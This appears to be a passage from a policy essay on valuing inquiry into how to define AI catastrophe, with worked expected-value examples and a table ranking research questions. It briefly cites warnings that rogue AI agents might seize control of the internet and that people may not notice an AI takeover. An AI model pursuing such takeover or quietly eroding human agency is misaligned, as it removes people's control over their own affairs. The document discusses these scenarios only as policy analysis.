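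Suppose a government is exactly 50% confident in the curtailed-potential definition and 50% in the extinction definition, and must choose between open release and doing nothing. Open release is worth 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 4, or 0.5. The government's credence in some unrelated theory of population ethics is imprecise, covering the range from 0.1 to 0.9. An adviser offers to reveal, for free, whether the theory and the curtailed-potential definition are both right or both wrong, or exactly one is right. Either answer would make the government's credence in the definition depend on its credence in the theory, so the former would widen from exactly 0.5 to the range from 0.1 to 0.9. At the bottom of that range, open release is worth 0.1 × 5 − 0.9 × 4, or −3.1. If the government judges options by their lowest expected value, it will do nothing whichever answer it hears. It can foresee this, so it should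 be willing to give up as much as 0.5 points to avoid being told.

The loss depends on the government abandoning its earlier plan. If it could commit to open release beforehand and keep to that whatever the adviser revealed, the answer would do no harm. Complete answers don't cause this loss either. A government whose weight on curtailed potential lies anywhere between 0.2 and 0.6, with the rest split equally, would gain at least 2.2 points by learning for certain whether that definition was right, at every weight in that range.

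DiGiovanni, who thinks we are clueless about the long-term effects of our actions, also worries that reflecting on a question changes which projects seem important to one's future self, possibly for the worse. The post argues in reply that a future self may differ too little for this to matter, and that it would be odd if even trying to become less clueless were no better justified than acting at random. The reply seems right for ordinary study, though people who expect to reason badly under pressure have some cause to worry.

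Events may also settle the choice before the inquiry ends. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported in January that participants at a meeting on AGI saw shortening expert forecasts as a reason to take precautions early. CNAS (2025) warned that debates about AGI quickly turn philosophical while practical decisions can't wait. In September 2026, according to the newsletter The Hornet, Amodei said that swarms of rogue AI agents might seize control of the internet within a year, perhaps in six months. If he is right, a two-year inquiry could finish too late.

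RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* explains why the long halt in particular may become harder to achieve. In its game-theoretic model, rivals keep to an agreement partly because they expect to be punished for cheating. As AGI seems closer, less time remains for punishment, so inspections deter less. The researchers recommend setting up domestic licensing, audits and registers of computing power before they are needed. Governments could do that while still debating what counts as a catastrophe.

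People may not notice when the time has run out. In TRANSCEND's *Will We Know if Artificial Intelligence Takes Over?*, the RAND researcher Benjamin Boudreaux warns that there may be no clear, dramatic moment when people lose their agency, and that the loss might even feel like a convenience. The opposite danger is spending all the time on emergencies. Hyperdimensional's *The Silent Consensus* argues that without some idea of which futures to avoid, people could make a wise decision at every step and still end up somewhere they didn't want to be.

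### Choosing which question to study

A government or foundation with limited time can choose its questions in five steps.

1. For each question, write down which intervention would be best under each possible answer. Drop the question if the intervention is always the same.
2. Calculate what a certain answer would be worth. No real inquiry can be worth more, so drop the question if studying it would cost more than that.
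3. Estimate how often the inquiry would give the right answer, using the record of similar inquiries, and recalculate.
4. Subtract the cost of the study and of any delay.
5. Compare what is left with the value of studying something else, including questions of fact.

The next table applies the first two steps to five questions, with equal weights. For the two questions of fact, it uses the earlier example's one-in-ten chance that governments would keep renewing the pause forever. It also treats the halt's score of −6 under curtailed potential as the average of two equally likely scores, 0 if governments later lift the halt and −12 if they never do.

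| Question | Value of a certain answer |
|---|---|
| Does permanent stagnation count as a catastrophe? | 3.67 |
| Does permanent disempowerment count if people survive? | 3.00 |
| Would governments ever lift a long halt? | 0.83 |
| Would governments renew a pause forever? | 0.30 |
| If stagnation doesn't count, does disempowerment? | 0.00 |

If an inquiry into whether stagnation counts as a catastrophe would be right more than 66% of the time, it is worth more than knowing for certain whether governments would lift the halt. If it would be less reliable than that, it could be better to study what governments would do. Political scientists can at least look at how long past emergency powers and moratoria lasted, while an inquiry into stagnation has no comparable record to draw on.

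The government should also set an end date for the inquiry and decide in advance what it will do if there is no answer by then. With equal weights, that would be the long halt, provided a halt is still possible then.
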